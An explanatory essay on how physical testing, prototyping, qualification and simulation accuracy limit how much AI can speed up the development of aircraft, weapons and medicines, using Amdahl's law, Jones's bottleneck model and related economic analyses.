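# Physical testing as a limit on AI-accelerated engineering and weapons development

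## How a new machine, weapon or drug is developed and tested

New aircraft, weapons and medicines are developed through a long cycle in which people decide what to make, build a version, try it on a bench, a test range or a hospital ward, and change it based on the results. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing share of the thinking in this cycle, but the trials still involve real objects, materials and organisms. A trial of this kind, as opposed to a calculation, is a physical test. If AI made design work a hundred times faster, how much sooner would a new fighter, missile or medicine be in use?

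How much AI can shorten a project depends a good deal on how much of the project is design. The US military takes almost 12 years on average to deliver the first version of a weapon system, according to *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Thomas Allen found in 1977 that the research and development teams he studied spent 77.3% of their time on experimentation and analysis. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) cites this figure to show how central testing is to design. Analysis is thinking, which AI could speed up, so the share of time that AI cannot shorten is smaller than 77%, though it is still unlikely to be small.

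AI agents (systems that pursue a goal using software tools) can now automate much of the research workflow apart from real-world experiments, according to *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026). Where research needs no such experiments, the output is already very large. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, after posing about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model. In hardware, AI models draw parts, lay out circuit boards and choose components, but Keil (2026) judges that they are not quite ready for serious engineering on their own in *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, an essay from the venture-capital firm a16z.

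### From research to production

Loch and colleagues use the example of a door lock, which is simple enough to follow through every stage. The mechanism has to stop a door from swinging open, let people open it from either side, and lock.

In research, people find facts that nobody has yet, such as how fast a new alloy corrodes in sea air. In design, engineers use those facts to choose a particular shape and material. The engineer in the example thinks a cylinder is probably the best of several possible shapes for the lock's barrel, but keeps a rectangular prism in reserve. A workshop then makes a prototype, an early working version built to learn from. In developmental testing, engineers try to find and fix faults. They might turn the key fifty thousand times, freeze the lock, or fill it with grit. If a spring cracks, they thicken it, build another lock and test again. Each round of designing,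 making, testing and learning what to change is called a design-build-test cycle, and a product may need many of them.

Once serious faults stop turning up, the finished design goes through qualification, the final tests to show that it meets its requirements. NASA runs these tests once per design, at the extremes of the conditions the product will face. Certification is an authority's formal approval that the product is safe or fit for use. At NASA, it is an audit in which the certifying authority receives all the evidence. Production follows, and every unit gets a shorter acceptance test to catch bad workmanship.

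NASA accepts a single round of testing for a design only if the design does not change afterwards. An AI that improved the lock every week would therefore never have a qualified lock unless somebody froze one version and put it through the tests.

Weapons also go through operational testing, in which the intended users try the weapon in realistic conditions. The National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) contrasts this with developmental testing. Developmental testers may push a system to its limits because they want to learn from its failures. Operational testers mostly use typical scenarios, with opposing forces and ordinarily trained troops, to confirm that the system meets its requirements. For the lock, operational testing would mean fitting it in fifty ordinary houses and having the families use it as they normally would.

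The table compares the lock's development stages with those of a major US weapon and a medicine. The weapon's stages follow the order in the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. A "milestone" is a point at which officials decide whether a programme can continue.

| Stage | Major US weapon | New medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Research and concept | Analysis of alternatives, then Milestone A | Study of the disease and choice of a target |
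| Prototype and early design | Prototypes and a preliminary design, then Milestone B | Synthesis of candidate molecules |
| Full design and developmental testing | Complete design and developmental tests, then Milestone C | Tests in cells and animals |
| Proof | Low-rate production and operational testing | Trials in people |
| Approval | Decision on full-rate production | Regulator's decision |
| Production | Full-rate production and deployment | Manufacture |

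The weapon's factory must start work before the operational test, because the test requires a system that represents what the factory will produce rather than a hand-built prototype. So some of the cost and delay of manufacturing comes before anyone knows whether the weapon is good enough to buy in quantity.

### What tests are for

*Sequential Testing in Product Development* (Thomke and Bell, 2001) models testing as an activity that generates information about design problems. Tests differ in who lacks that information. A test can uncover a fact about nature that nobody knew, reveal a fault that the designers overlooked, or prove to somebody else that the thing works when the designers already know it does. One trial can serve more than one of these purposes, but better thinking helps much more with some than with others.

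In scientific discovery, reasoning can identify the measurement most worth making, but it cannot supply the result. As DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory puts it, "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model." Two cases in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) show how valuable a good guess can still be. Gary Peltz of Stanford was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. He chose two candidates from his own expertise, and the company's Co-Scientist agent chose three. In live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of the agent's drugs blocked the scarring. The agent had chosen better, but it took the cell tests to establish that. The microbiologist José Penadés gave Co-Scientist a problem on which his team had spent most of a decade. Within two days it returned five possible explanations and ranked the team's own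 unpublished answer first. Google DeepMind estimates that the insight would have saved the team years, which is plausible. But Penadés could recognise the right answer among the five because his laboratory had already done the experiments.

Testing to find faults is much easier to reduce. An engineer who foresees that the spring will crack avoids a whole design-build-test cycle, including the wait for a new lock. NASA advises its projects to catch errors early and at the lowest level of assembly, where changes are least disruptive, and engineers can review drawings before any bench test. In principle, a good enough designer could remove most of these cycles, leaving only those caused by faults that do not appear in the drawings. Keil describes parts that each match their drawing but do not fit together, because small permitted errors add up across the assembly. A designer can allow for this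 only by knowing how much the factory's parts actually vary, which someone has to measure.

AI does least to reduce the testing needed to prove that a design works. Even if an AI designs a flawless lock and correctly predicts that it will work, the prediction is of little use to a buyer who has no separate reason to trust it. Arithmetic from Loch and colleagues shows how repeated tests build confidence. If a test gives the right answer nine times in ten and the buyer starts at even odds on whether the lock works, the buyer should be 90% confident after one pass, about 98.8% after a second independent pass and about 99.9% after a third. No finite number of passes brings certainty, so somebody has to decide how much confidence is enough. That decision sets the number of tests, however good the designer is. AI can help to plan the trials and analyse the results, and it might persuade an authority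 to accept other kinds of evidence, but the authority has to agree.

These differences suggest that AI will speed up some fields more than others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that each discipline's rate of gain will depend on how well it can remove the bottleneck of checking results. Mathematics is the extreme case, since a computer can check a proof against formal rules. Hall (2026) points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that checking a predicted protein function requires a laboratory to make the protein and a living system to test it in.

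### Tests side by side and tests in sequence

Tests that don't depend on each other's results can run at the same time. A lock maker comparing ten alloys in salt spray, for example, can corrode ten samples in the same week. But a thicker spring meant to fix a crack can be tested only after the original spring has cracked. A project's serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the previous result. It sets a minimum duration that extra money and test benches do not shorten.

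Loch and colleagues work out when to test in parallel and when in sequence. Their engineer has $N$ candidate designs, exactly one of which is best, and a probability for each. Every test costs $c$, and every round of testing costs a further $c_\tau$ in delay, however many tests are in it. Testing everything at once takes one round and wastes tests. Testing one candidate at a time wastes rounds. Between those extremes the cheapest plan sorts the candidates from most to least likely and divides them into $n$ batches, where

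$$n = \left\lfloor \tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{2cN}{c_\tau}} \right\rfloor$$

and the last batch is always empty.

Suppose an engineer has ten barrel shapes that are equally likely to be the best, and a round of delay costs as much as one test. The formula gives $n = 5$, which means four real batches, of four, three, two and one candidates. On average the engineer finds the best shape after 2 rounds and 6.5 tests, at a total cost of 8.5. Testing all ten at once, or one by one, would cost 11.

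Now suppose that AI makes design nearly instant, so the project spends most of its time waiting for results, and the company becomes willing to run up to twenty extra tests to avoid one round of delay. The best plan is to test all ten shapes together. This reduces the expected number of rounds from 2 to 1 and raises the expected number of tests from 6.5 to 10. Faster design can therefore shorten the testing stage too, by making it worthwhile to run more tests at once. But testing still takes at least one round, and the company needs enough benches to run ten tests together.

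Another assumption of the model is that the engineer can list all the candidates beforehand. This is reasonable for barrel shapes but much less so for a new engine or a new class of drug, where the failure of one version often suggests the next. Noisy or unrealistic tests, however, make parallel testing more attractive, because engineers learn less from each result and so lose less by not waiting for it.

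### Physical waits and institutional waits

Even a single round of building and testing involves several kinds of delay, some of them physical. A machinist has to cut the part, a ship or plane has to carry it, and a material has to age before anyone can see how it ages. Automated laboratories can't remove all of these delays, because cells need time to grow and reactions take time to finish. Google DeepMind acknowledges this, though it is investing in such laboratories. A missing component can also hold up a test. Keil recounts that in 2006 SpaceX had to delay an engine firing of its Falcon 1 rocket on a Pacific island because it lacked a capacitor, a tiny electrical component, and the nearest one in stock was roughly 6,000 miles away.

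Other delays are institutional and occur when the object is ready to test but the people or the permission are not. Before a formal test, NASA projects typically review whether everything is ready. If a result differs from the requirements, the testers should stop and file a report. A board may then have to rule on the discrepancy, and changing the product can mean planning and running the test again. GAO blames the slowness of US weapons programmes on "rigid, sequential steps" and says leading companies instead design, test and gather feedback in repeated rounds.

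Many delays have both physical and institutional causes. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations of how each would behave cut the list to forty. The programme picks six to synthesise, but only two fit into the schedule of the instrument that has to measure them. The instrument's capacity is a physical limit, but its schedule also depends on what the institution chose to fund, whose work it puts first and how long the safety review takes. A government could buy a second instrument, but building it would also take time.

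Capable AI could reasonably be expected to shorten the institutional waits too, since choosing between proposals, writing safety cases and reading evidence are all mental work. DeBardeleben raises this point and grants much of it, but argues that an accountable person or body still has to accept the risk, even if an agent prepares the risk assessment. That seems right as a description of present institutions, but it does not explain why acceptance should take months. A good part of the delay may be paperwork that AI could complete in an afternoon.

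There are early signs that work is piling up at the physical testing stage. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. According to Hall, about 44% of them said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. This is what one would expect if ideas had become easier to generate while laboratory time remained as scarce as before. However, the findings are self-reported, and recruiting through online panels may have drawn in too many heavy users of AI.

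Forecasters who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree widely about what follows, in large part because of the physical stages of development. Some expect a vast population of superhuman AI workers to produce radically new technologies within a year or two. Others expect those workers to be held up waiting for physical facilities. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that once intelligence is abundant, laboratories, production lines and test ranges become the scarce and valuable resources. Deciding between these views for a given weapon or drug would require an estimate of how many rounds of building and testing it needs and how long each round must last. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) observes that people have thought hard about how good the AIs might be but very little about how hard particular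 technologies are to develop. It could point to only one public analysis that takes a specific technology, makes explicit assumptions about AI, and works out how fast the technology could arrive.

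## How much a project gains when only its design work speeds up

Suppose a new aircraft takes ten years to develop, including three years of design. If AI did the design work instantly, the aircraft would still take seven years. Development would be about 1.4 times as fast, which is the most that speeding up design alone could achieve.

### Amdahl's law

The general form of this calculation is Amdahl's law. Set the original duration of a project to 1. Let $f$ be the share of that time that AI can accelerate, and $S$ the number of times faster that part becomes. The accelerated part now takes $f/S$ instead of $f$, while the rest still takes $1-f$. The speed-up is the old duration divided by the new one:

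$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + \frac{f}{S}}$$

As $S$ grows without limit, $f/S$ approaches zero and the speed-up approaches $1/(1-f)$, which is the upper bound on the gain from accelerating design work alone.

| Share of time accelerated ($f$) | Speed-up if that part is 10 times faster | Speed-up if 100 times faster | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
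| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

If design is a fifth of the project, making it ten times faster captures nearly all of the possible gain. Going from ten times faster to a hundred matters only when $f$ is large. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to chip design and assumes that engineers spend 20% of their time writing or editing a candidate design. An AI that did this 20 times faster would speed up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235. But the 20% is an illustration, and an AI that also helped with debugging and verification would speed up a larger share of the work.

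Amdahl's law comes from an argument about computers. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was answering people who thought that progress in computing would come from connecting many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were for managing data, and these seemed to require sequential processing. Amdahl thought a specialised machine might cut this work by a factor of two but hardly by three, and concluded that extra processors could raise speed at most five to seven times. The law's formula gives about the same range, with a maximum speed-up of 5 when the sequential share is 20% and 7 when it is 14%.

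The values of $f$ available for engineering are mostly guesses. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests that AI could address perhaps 30% of what slows down commercial aviation, which gives the same factor of 1.4 as for the aircraft above. The other 70% includes prototypes, thousands of hours of physical tests, regulators, supply chains and the replacement of existing fleets. Duraisamy's guess for pure mathematics is 90%, which allows a tenfold gain.

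AI companies' own research provides a rough check on how much speeding up one part of a project speeds up the whole. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had made its staff about four times more productive, although Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what that figure means. According to METR (2026), the company put the gain in its overall research and development at "well short of" twofold. The two figures should differ somewhat, because AI research depends on computing power as well as on people. METR's author guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times more productive for the overall pace to double. Amdahl's law would give the same result if the researchers' work took up 70% of the time. On that guess, a fourfold gain would have slightly more than doubled the pace, so either the staff's productivity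 rose less than fourfold or computing power limits the work more than the guess allows.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories objected to this after his group ran three physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was sequential, so the law would allow speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. They were higher because the group had given the bigger machine bigger problems, in which the sequential part took about as long as before while the part that the processors could share grew with their number. Gustafson argued that people use more powerful computers this way in practice, keeping the running time roughly constant and asking for a more detailed answer.

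Engineers may well do the same with AI. If design work took almost no time, an aircraft company could examine a thousand wing shapes instead of ten and deliver a better aircraft on the old schedule. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a similar point about people who work with many AI agents. The agents divide the routine subtasks among themselves, but a person still has to think through the novel parts, so extra agents help people handle more routine problems in the same time rather than finish a novel one much sooner.

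### A project with repeated cycles

Amdahl's law treats design as a single block of time. In most hardware projects, design comes back in every design-build-test cycle, and the number of cycles can change too. A slightly richer model has $k$ cycles, each with a time $d$ for design, $b$ for building and $t$ for testing, followed by a qualification period $q$:

$$T = k(d + b + t) + q$$

A hypothetical project has six cycles, each with eight months of design, six of building and four of testing, plus 24 months of qualification. It takes 132 months, or 11 years, in total. Each row of the table adds one improvement to those in the rows above it.

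| Change | Calculation | Months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × (8 + 6 + 4) + 24 | 132 | 1 |
| Design takes almost no time | 6 × (0 + 6 + 4) + 24 | 84 | 1.6 |
| Half as many cycles | 3 × (0 + 6 + 4) + 24 | 54 | 2.4 |
| Building and testing take half as long | 3 × (0 + 3 + 2) + 24 | 39 | 3.4 |
| Qualification takes half as long | 3 × (0 + 3 + 2) + 12 | 27 | 4.9 |

Design time falls close to zero only if the AI produces everything the workshop needs, including the drawings, analysis and manufacturing instructions, and the company acts on its output at once. If human reviewers took two months in each cycle to check and approve the AI's design, the project would take 96 months, and the speed-up would fall from 1.6 to 1.4.

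To halve the number of cycles, the AI would have to foresee about half of the problems that prototypes now reveal, whether through better judgement, simulation or tests that provide more information per round. An AI that produced designs instantly but made the same mistakes as today's engineers would still need six cycles.

Building and testing in half the time takes machine tools, stocks of parts, spare test rigs and people to run them at night. Much of this depends on money and organisation. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Capable, a San Francisco startup that announced a laboratory able to go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six modules designs drugs. The others include rapid synthesis, quality control, cell testing and mouse testing, which the company brought together to avoid the usual waits.

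The last step, qualification, depends on the customer or regulator. Halving the time it takes would require them to accept less evidence or a different kind, or require the company to run more of the required tests in parallel.

Each improvement speeds up the project more when combined with the others. Halving qualification always saves 12 months. On its own, it would shorten the project from 132 months to 120, a speed-up of 1.1. As the last step in the table, it raises the speed-up from 3.4 to 4.9. The same is true of faster design. If a company made every other change in the table, the project would take 51 months, and instant design would then nearly halve that.

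The company could also use the time it saves to run more cycles. With instant design, ten rounds of building and testing plus qualification would take 124 months, slightly less than the original six-round project. The customer would wait almost as long but get a product that had gone through four more rounds of improvement.

The model probably overstates the gain from fast design because it puts every activity in sequence, whereas real teams often start designing the next version while the workshop is still building the current one. Suppose half of the design time in each cycle already overlaps with building and testing. The original project then takes 108 months, and instant design brings it to the same 84, a speed-up of only 1.3. So $f$ should be based on the calendar time during which all other work is waiting for the designers, rather than on design's share of staff hours.

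### Moving money from fast tasks to slow ones

If AI makes design nearly free, a company can spend the money it saves on other work. Amdahl's law leaves this out. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), includes it in a model of a research organisation that divides a fixed budget among many tasks to make the fastest progress. People can do any of the tasks, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some of them.

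In this model the effect of AI depends on three quantities. One is the share of tasks that AI can perform, and another is how productive it is at them. The third, $\theta$ (theta), measures how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the whole. If $r(j)$ is the output of task $j$, the pace of progress is proportional to

$$\left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\,dj\right]^{1/\theta}$$

This is a generalised average. With $\theta = 1$ it is the ordinary average, so strong performance on one task can make up for poor performance on another. With $\theta = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, in which low values dominate. As $\theta$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the performance on the worst task. In a 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Jones gave an example in which every task starts with a productivity of one, and half of the tasks then become infinitely productive. The harmonic mean rises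 only from one to two.

Jones takes $\theta = -1$ as the main case. If $s$ is the share of the budget that originally went on the tasks that become infinitely productive, the largest possible gain in the pace of progress is then

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)^2}$$

which is the square of Amdahl's cap when each task takes the same share of the time as of the money. Official figures for the US and other rich countries put labour at about two-thirds of research spending, so Jones gives machines and other non-labour inputs the remaining third.

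| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of original spending | Amdahl's cap | Jones's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 1/6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| All machine tasks | 1/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 14/15 | 15 | 225 |

The speed-up is 2.25 rather than 1.5 if the laboratory uses the money saved on machine tasks to hire more researchers. Suppose a project takes 12 months and costs \$3 million. Machine tasks take four of those months and \$1 million, and human tasks take eight months and \$2 million. If the machine tasks become instant and free, eight months remain, which is Amdahl's speed-up of 1.5. With the \$1 million it saved, the laboratory can hire 50% more researchers. If the work divides neatly among them, they finish the human tasks in five and a third months, which raises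 the speed-up to 2.25.

The extra gain depends on whether money can shorten the remaining stages. A laboratory can hire more technicians or rent a second instrument, but spending more does not make a cell culture grow faster or fit a winter's weathering of a coating into a week. In the invented hardware project, instant design gave a speed-up of 1.6. If design took the same share of the budget as of the schedule, and the money saved could shorten every remaining stage in proportion, the speed-up would be about 2.5. A real project would probably fall between these figures, and nearer to 1.6 if it spends most of its time on tests of fixed length.

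The cap of 225 needs care when the work is physical, because it assumes that every machine task becomes infinitely productive, including those done by microscopes, particle accelerators and test equipment. Jones notes that such large gains would be even harder to reach if AI did only some of the machine tasks. Under the formula, if AI takes over 90% of human tasks but only half of the machine tasks, the cap falls from 225 to about 18. With 25% of human tasks and half of the machine tasks, it falls from 4 to 2.25.

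Jones concludes that how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. For a tenfold gain at $\theta = -1$, AI has to take over at least roughly half of human research tasks, however intelligent it is. If it took over 60%, machine productivity would also have to rise about 100 times, but at 80% a tenfold rise would be enough. These figures assume that machines already do half of all research tasks. The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would therefore not bring a tenfold gain to a field in which most human tasks have to happen outside a computer.

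The results describe the pace of progress per dollar just after AI improves, which differs slightly from the time needed to finish one project. In many fields each advance makes the next one harder, so the longer-run gain would be smaller. The model of automated AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has a cap of the same form, in which tasks that only humans can do make up a growing share of research costs and eventually determine the pace of research.

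### How strong the bottlenecks are

All of these caps depend heavily on $\theta$, so the evidence for a value near $-1$ matters a great deal. With machine tasks at a third of spending, the cap is 2.25 at $\theta = -1$, 3.4 at $\theta = -0.5$, and more than 11 at $\theta = -0.2$.

The main evidence is a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated $\theta$ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it to be negative in all of them, with a median of about $-1$. But they based the estimates on how results varied with the people who did the work. Jones acknowledges this in a footnote and holds that the same analytical principles apply to machines. That may be true, but human researchers differ from one another far less than they differ from a machine that works thousands of times faster, and the study did not observe anyone reorganising a laboratory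 around such a machine.

Jones also gives historical examples. Inverting the matrix for a regression on a large dataset would take an economist a lifetime by hand and takes a computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. Telescopes vastly improved on the human eye, but cosmologists are still struggling to understand dark matter. These examples suggest that extreme gains on one task run into limits elsewhere. They are weaker evidence for a particular number because, as Jones conceded in the talk, nobody has a good measure of how fast economics progresses. The examples also all involve tools that do one narrow job, so they are less informative about an AI that can do most of the thinking in a project, including working out what is holding it up.

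### Why more researchers may not help

AI could also greatly enlarge the research workforce, because a company can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that standard growth models overestimate what those copies could achieve. A firm that doubles its workers, machines and land can make twice as many goods by repeating what it already does, but if two research teams do the same work, they produce the same blueprint, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the problem into different useful pieces, have people or AIs work on them at the same time, and fit the results together.

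Trammell's example is a project to make a robot factory produce each robot faster or more cheaply. The factory will not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the project. The engineers have to identify improvements, install them and test them, and they will probably need several rounds because each result affects what to try next. This need for successive rounds is called serial depth, and it is represented by $k$ in the cycle model. A million extra AI designers could bring $d$ close to zero, but they would not change $k$, $b$ or $t$ unless they found a different way to run the project.

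Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever allows more research to happen at once. Examples include better ways of coordinating teams of AI agents and an accurate simulator of a production line, which would let engineers try many changes at once without touching the real line. At any given time, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them in parallel. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer. Automation could reverse this by making them abundant very quickly.

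What happens after AI has automated research then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- It improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort. Progress then accelerates as the standard models predict.
- It improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole. Progress still accelerates without limit, but it takes longer to do so.
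- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell says the question has barely been studied, and proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem to see when the extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work. AI could also speed up research in ways other than adding more agents. Individual AIs may become much better at judging which ideas are worth pursuing, and developers may learn to make them think in more varied ways than today's near-identical copies. Better judgement would matter a good deal for hardware, because a team that chooses well needs fewer rounds of testing.

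Trammell writes mainly about AI research, where even long experiments are computations that a faster chip can shorten. The argument seems at least as strong for aircraft or weapons, because a faster chip doesn't make a casting cool sooner and each additional parallel test needs another physical prototype.

### If the slow stages also change

The main objection to all of these calculations is that $k$, $b$, $t$ and $q$ are not fixed. Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the job stays the same, which makes sense for a given program on a given computer. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) considers the assumption outdated even there, because modern computers combine many kinds of specialised hardware. An engineering organisation has even more freedom to change how it works. If design took almost no time, its managers would have a strong reason to reorganise everything else to take advantage of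 that. Amdahl recognised this possibility in 1967, observing that engineers had overcome each earlier bottleneck, although it is hard to foresee how they will overcome the current one, since an easy one would already be gone.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, develops the objection in most detail. It concerns AI research with fixed computing power and a number of AI researchers that grows without limit. Economists' estimates of a parameter like $\theta$ run from about $-1.2$ to $-0.15$, which would cap the acceleration at between 2 and 100 times. The paper gives several reasons to distrust the lower end of that range. The estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, but the forecasts apply them to changes of many factors of ten. Most of the estimates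 also cover short periods. Bottlenecks appear weaker over longer periods, perhaps because firms invent methods that make better use of whatever has become abundant, and AIs that think quickly might find such methods in weeks. Finally, the estimates measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones.

The last of these points applies well to hardware, since more designers mostly reduce $d$, while smarter designers can also reduce $k$. The others apply less well, because a new production method for software may need only new code, but one for hardware often needs a new factory or test rig. Forethought expects reorganisation to achieve much less in a washing-machine factory than in AI research, where researchers can shrink their experiments, stop them early and optimise every layer of the software. Even for AI research, it gives only a 10–40% chance that rapid, software-driven progress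 would overcome the limits on computing power.

Growth models also differ on how much bottlenecks matter in the end. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to explosive growth within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough. This is consistent with Jones, whose caps also rise steeply once AI can do most of the tasks. The difference is in how soon AI could take over the slow physical tasks.

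In parts of mathematics, every stage of a project can become fast. The FunSearch system paired a language model with a program that automatically scored its proposals. As DeBardeleben recounts, it produced the largest improvement in 20 years to a known bound on the cap set problem, a question about avoiding patterns in sets of points. A computer could complete the build and test stages of the cycle model quickly, so the system could run a huge number of cycles. A trial in people cannot run inside a computer, but AI may be able to shorten parts of the wait. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* gives the example of software that searches health records for suitable patients, which could speed up the slow recruitment of volunteers.

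How much faster the invented hardware project could go depends on which stages can be shortened. If AI designed so well that a single prototype was enough, and the company also halved the times for building, testing and qualification, the project would take 17 months instead of 132, which is nearly eight times faster. Qualification would take up 12 of those 17 months. To go ten times faster, the company would have to finish in about 13 months. Building and testing the prototype would take five of them, leaving about eight for a qualification programme that originally took two years.

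## What simulation can replace, and where it goes wrong

The hypothetical project in the last section could finish nearly eight times faster, but only if one prototype was enough, so engineers would have to find nearly all the faults before building anything. Their main tool for this is simulation, which means computing how a design will behave instead of measuring it. Some simulations are good enough to replace physical tests and others are badly wrong, sometimes for the same wing at different angles to the airflow.

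### How engineers build a simulation

An engineering simulation starts from equations. For air flowing around an aircraft, these are the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the mass, momentum and energy of a moving fluid. No computer can solve them in full detail for a whole airliner, so engineers approximate, for example by replacing the smallest swirls of air with a formula for their average effect. They then divide space into small cells and time into short steps, which is called discretization. They supply inputs such as the aircraft's shape and speed, run the calculation, and validate it by checking the results against physical measurements.

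Ashton, Clark and colleagues (2026) followed these steps in *HiLiftAeroML* to create a public collection of 1,800 simulations. They started from a NASA research design for an airliner, with its slats and flaps (the movable surfaces at the front and back of the wing) extended as for take-off or landing. They set the slats and flaps in 180 ways and simulated each version at ten angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), using 300 to 500 million cells per simulation. To validate the simulations, they compared the forces on one landing configuration with wind-tunnel measurements at three angles and found reasonable agreement. They also checked the pressures on a closely related configuration, but they caution that these checks do not establish the same accuracy for all 180 versions.

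Two simulations can agree with each other and both be wrong. The High Lift Prediction Workshop's *HLPW5 Overall Summary* (2024) compares many groups' simulations of the same NASA design. In one exercise, the groups simulated a simple wing and body and computed the lift coefficient, a standard measure of lift that accounts for wing size and air speed. Programs that used the same approximation of turbulence gave answers between 1.076 and 1.080, which showed that they were solving the chosen equations consistently. But other approximations gave different answers, and nobody had yet measured the real lift.

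### Four sources of error

A simulation can go wrong for at least four reasons:

- The model is wrong or only approximate. A formula for the average effect of small eddies may suit the flow over a fuselage and fail where air comes away from a flap.
- The calculation is too coarse. The cells may be larger than the features that matter, or the run may stop before the flow has settled.
- The engineers don't know enough about the real object, such as how rough a wing's surface is or which impurities a crystal contains.
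- The model leaves out an interaction. Air pushes on a wing, the wing bends, and the bent wing changes the airflow. A simulation of a rigid wing misses this however finely it divides the air.

More computing power fixes only the errors that come from a coarse grid. At the 2024 workshop, one simulation on a very fine grid appeared to converge on a maximum lift that was too low. A coarser simulation came closer to the experimental result because it treated the airflow over the slats as smooth rather than turbulent.

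AI could help with the other three to very different degrees. It may find better approximations, and an AI that thinks of more possibilities than a human team should leave out fewer interactions. But somebody would still have to measure the roughness of a particular wing.

### Airflow and turbulence

Air passing over a wing breaks up into eddies, the smallest a tiny fraction of the size of the largest. A calculation that follows all of them needs cells smaller than the smallest eddy. The size of that eddy depends on the Reynolds number, the ratio of the air's inertia to its stickiness, which rises with the aircraft's size and speed. Yang and Griffin (2020), in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, estimated how the computation needed grows with the Reynolds number for a turbulent layer of air along a flat plate.

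| Method | What the computer follows | Cost grows as | Cost at 10 times the Reynolds number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | Every eddy | $Re^{2.91}$ | About 810 times |
| Large-eddy simulation | The larger eddies, including those next to the surface | $Re^{2.72}$ | About 520 times |
| Wall-modelled large-eddy simulation | The larger eddies, with a formula for the layer next to the surface | $Re^{1.14}$ | About 14 times |

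Industry also uses Reynolds-averaged simulation, which needs less computing power because it computes only the average flow and models all the turbulence with a formula. An AI with much more computing power could use the more detailed methods in this table, but simulating every eddy around an airliner would take enormously more.

The approximations work best when air follows the surface smoothly, as it does over most of an aircraft in cruise. Lozano-Durán, Bose and Moin (2021), in *Performance of wall-modeled LES with boundary-layer-conforming grids for external aerodynamics*, simulated a wing and fuselage that NASA had tested in a wind tunnel. Even on coarse grids, the simulated pressures over the main part of the wing were within 5% of the measured ones. A run without surface friction gave very similar pressures, because in this kind of flow the air farther from the surface largely determines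 the pressure.

Air speeds close to the surface were harder to predict. The errors were below 5% along the fuselage, larger where the wing joins the body, and largest where the flow had separated from the surface. The simulated patch of separated flow was about 100 mm long and 60 mm wide, while oil on the wind-tunnel model marked out a patch of 120 by 80 mm, although the two methods are not strictly comparable. Finer grids reduced the errors in this area so slowly that Lozano-Durán and colleagues judged that relying on them alone would take too much computation. Placing the cells better helped more. A grid of 12 million cells matched to the thickness of the air layer near the surface was more accurate than an evenly spaced one of 31 million.

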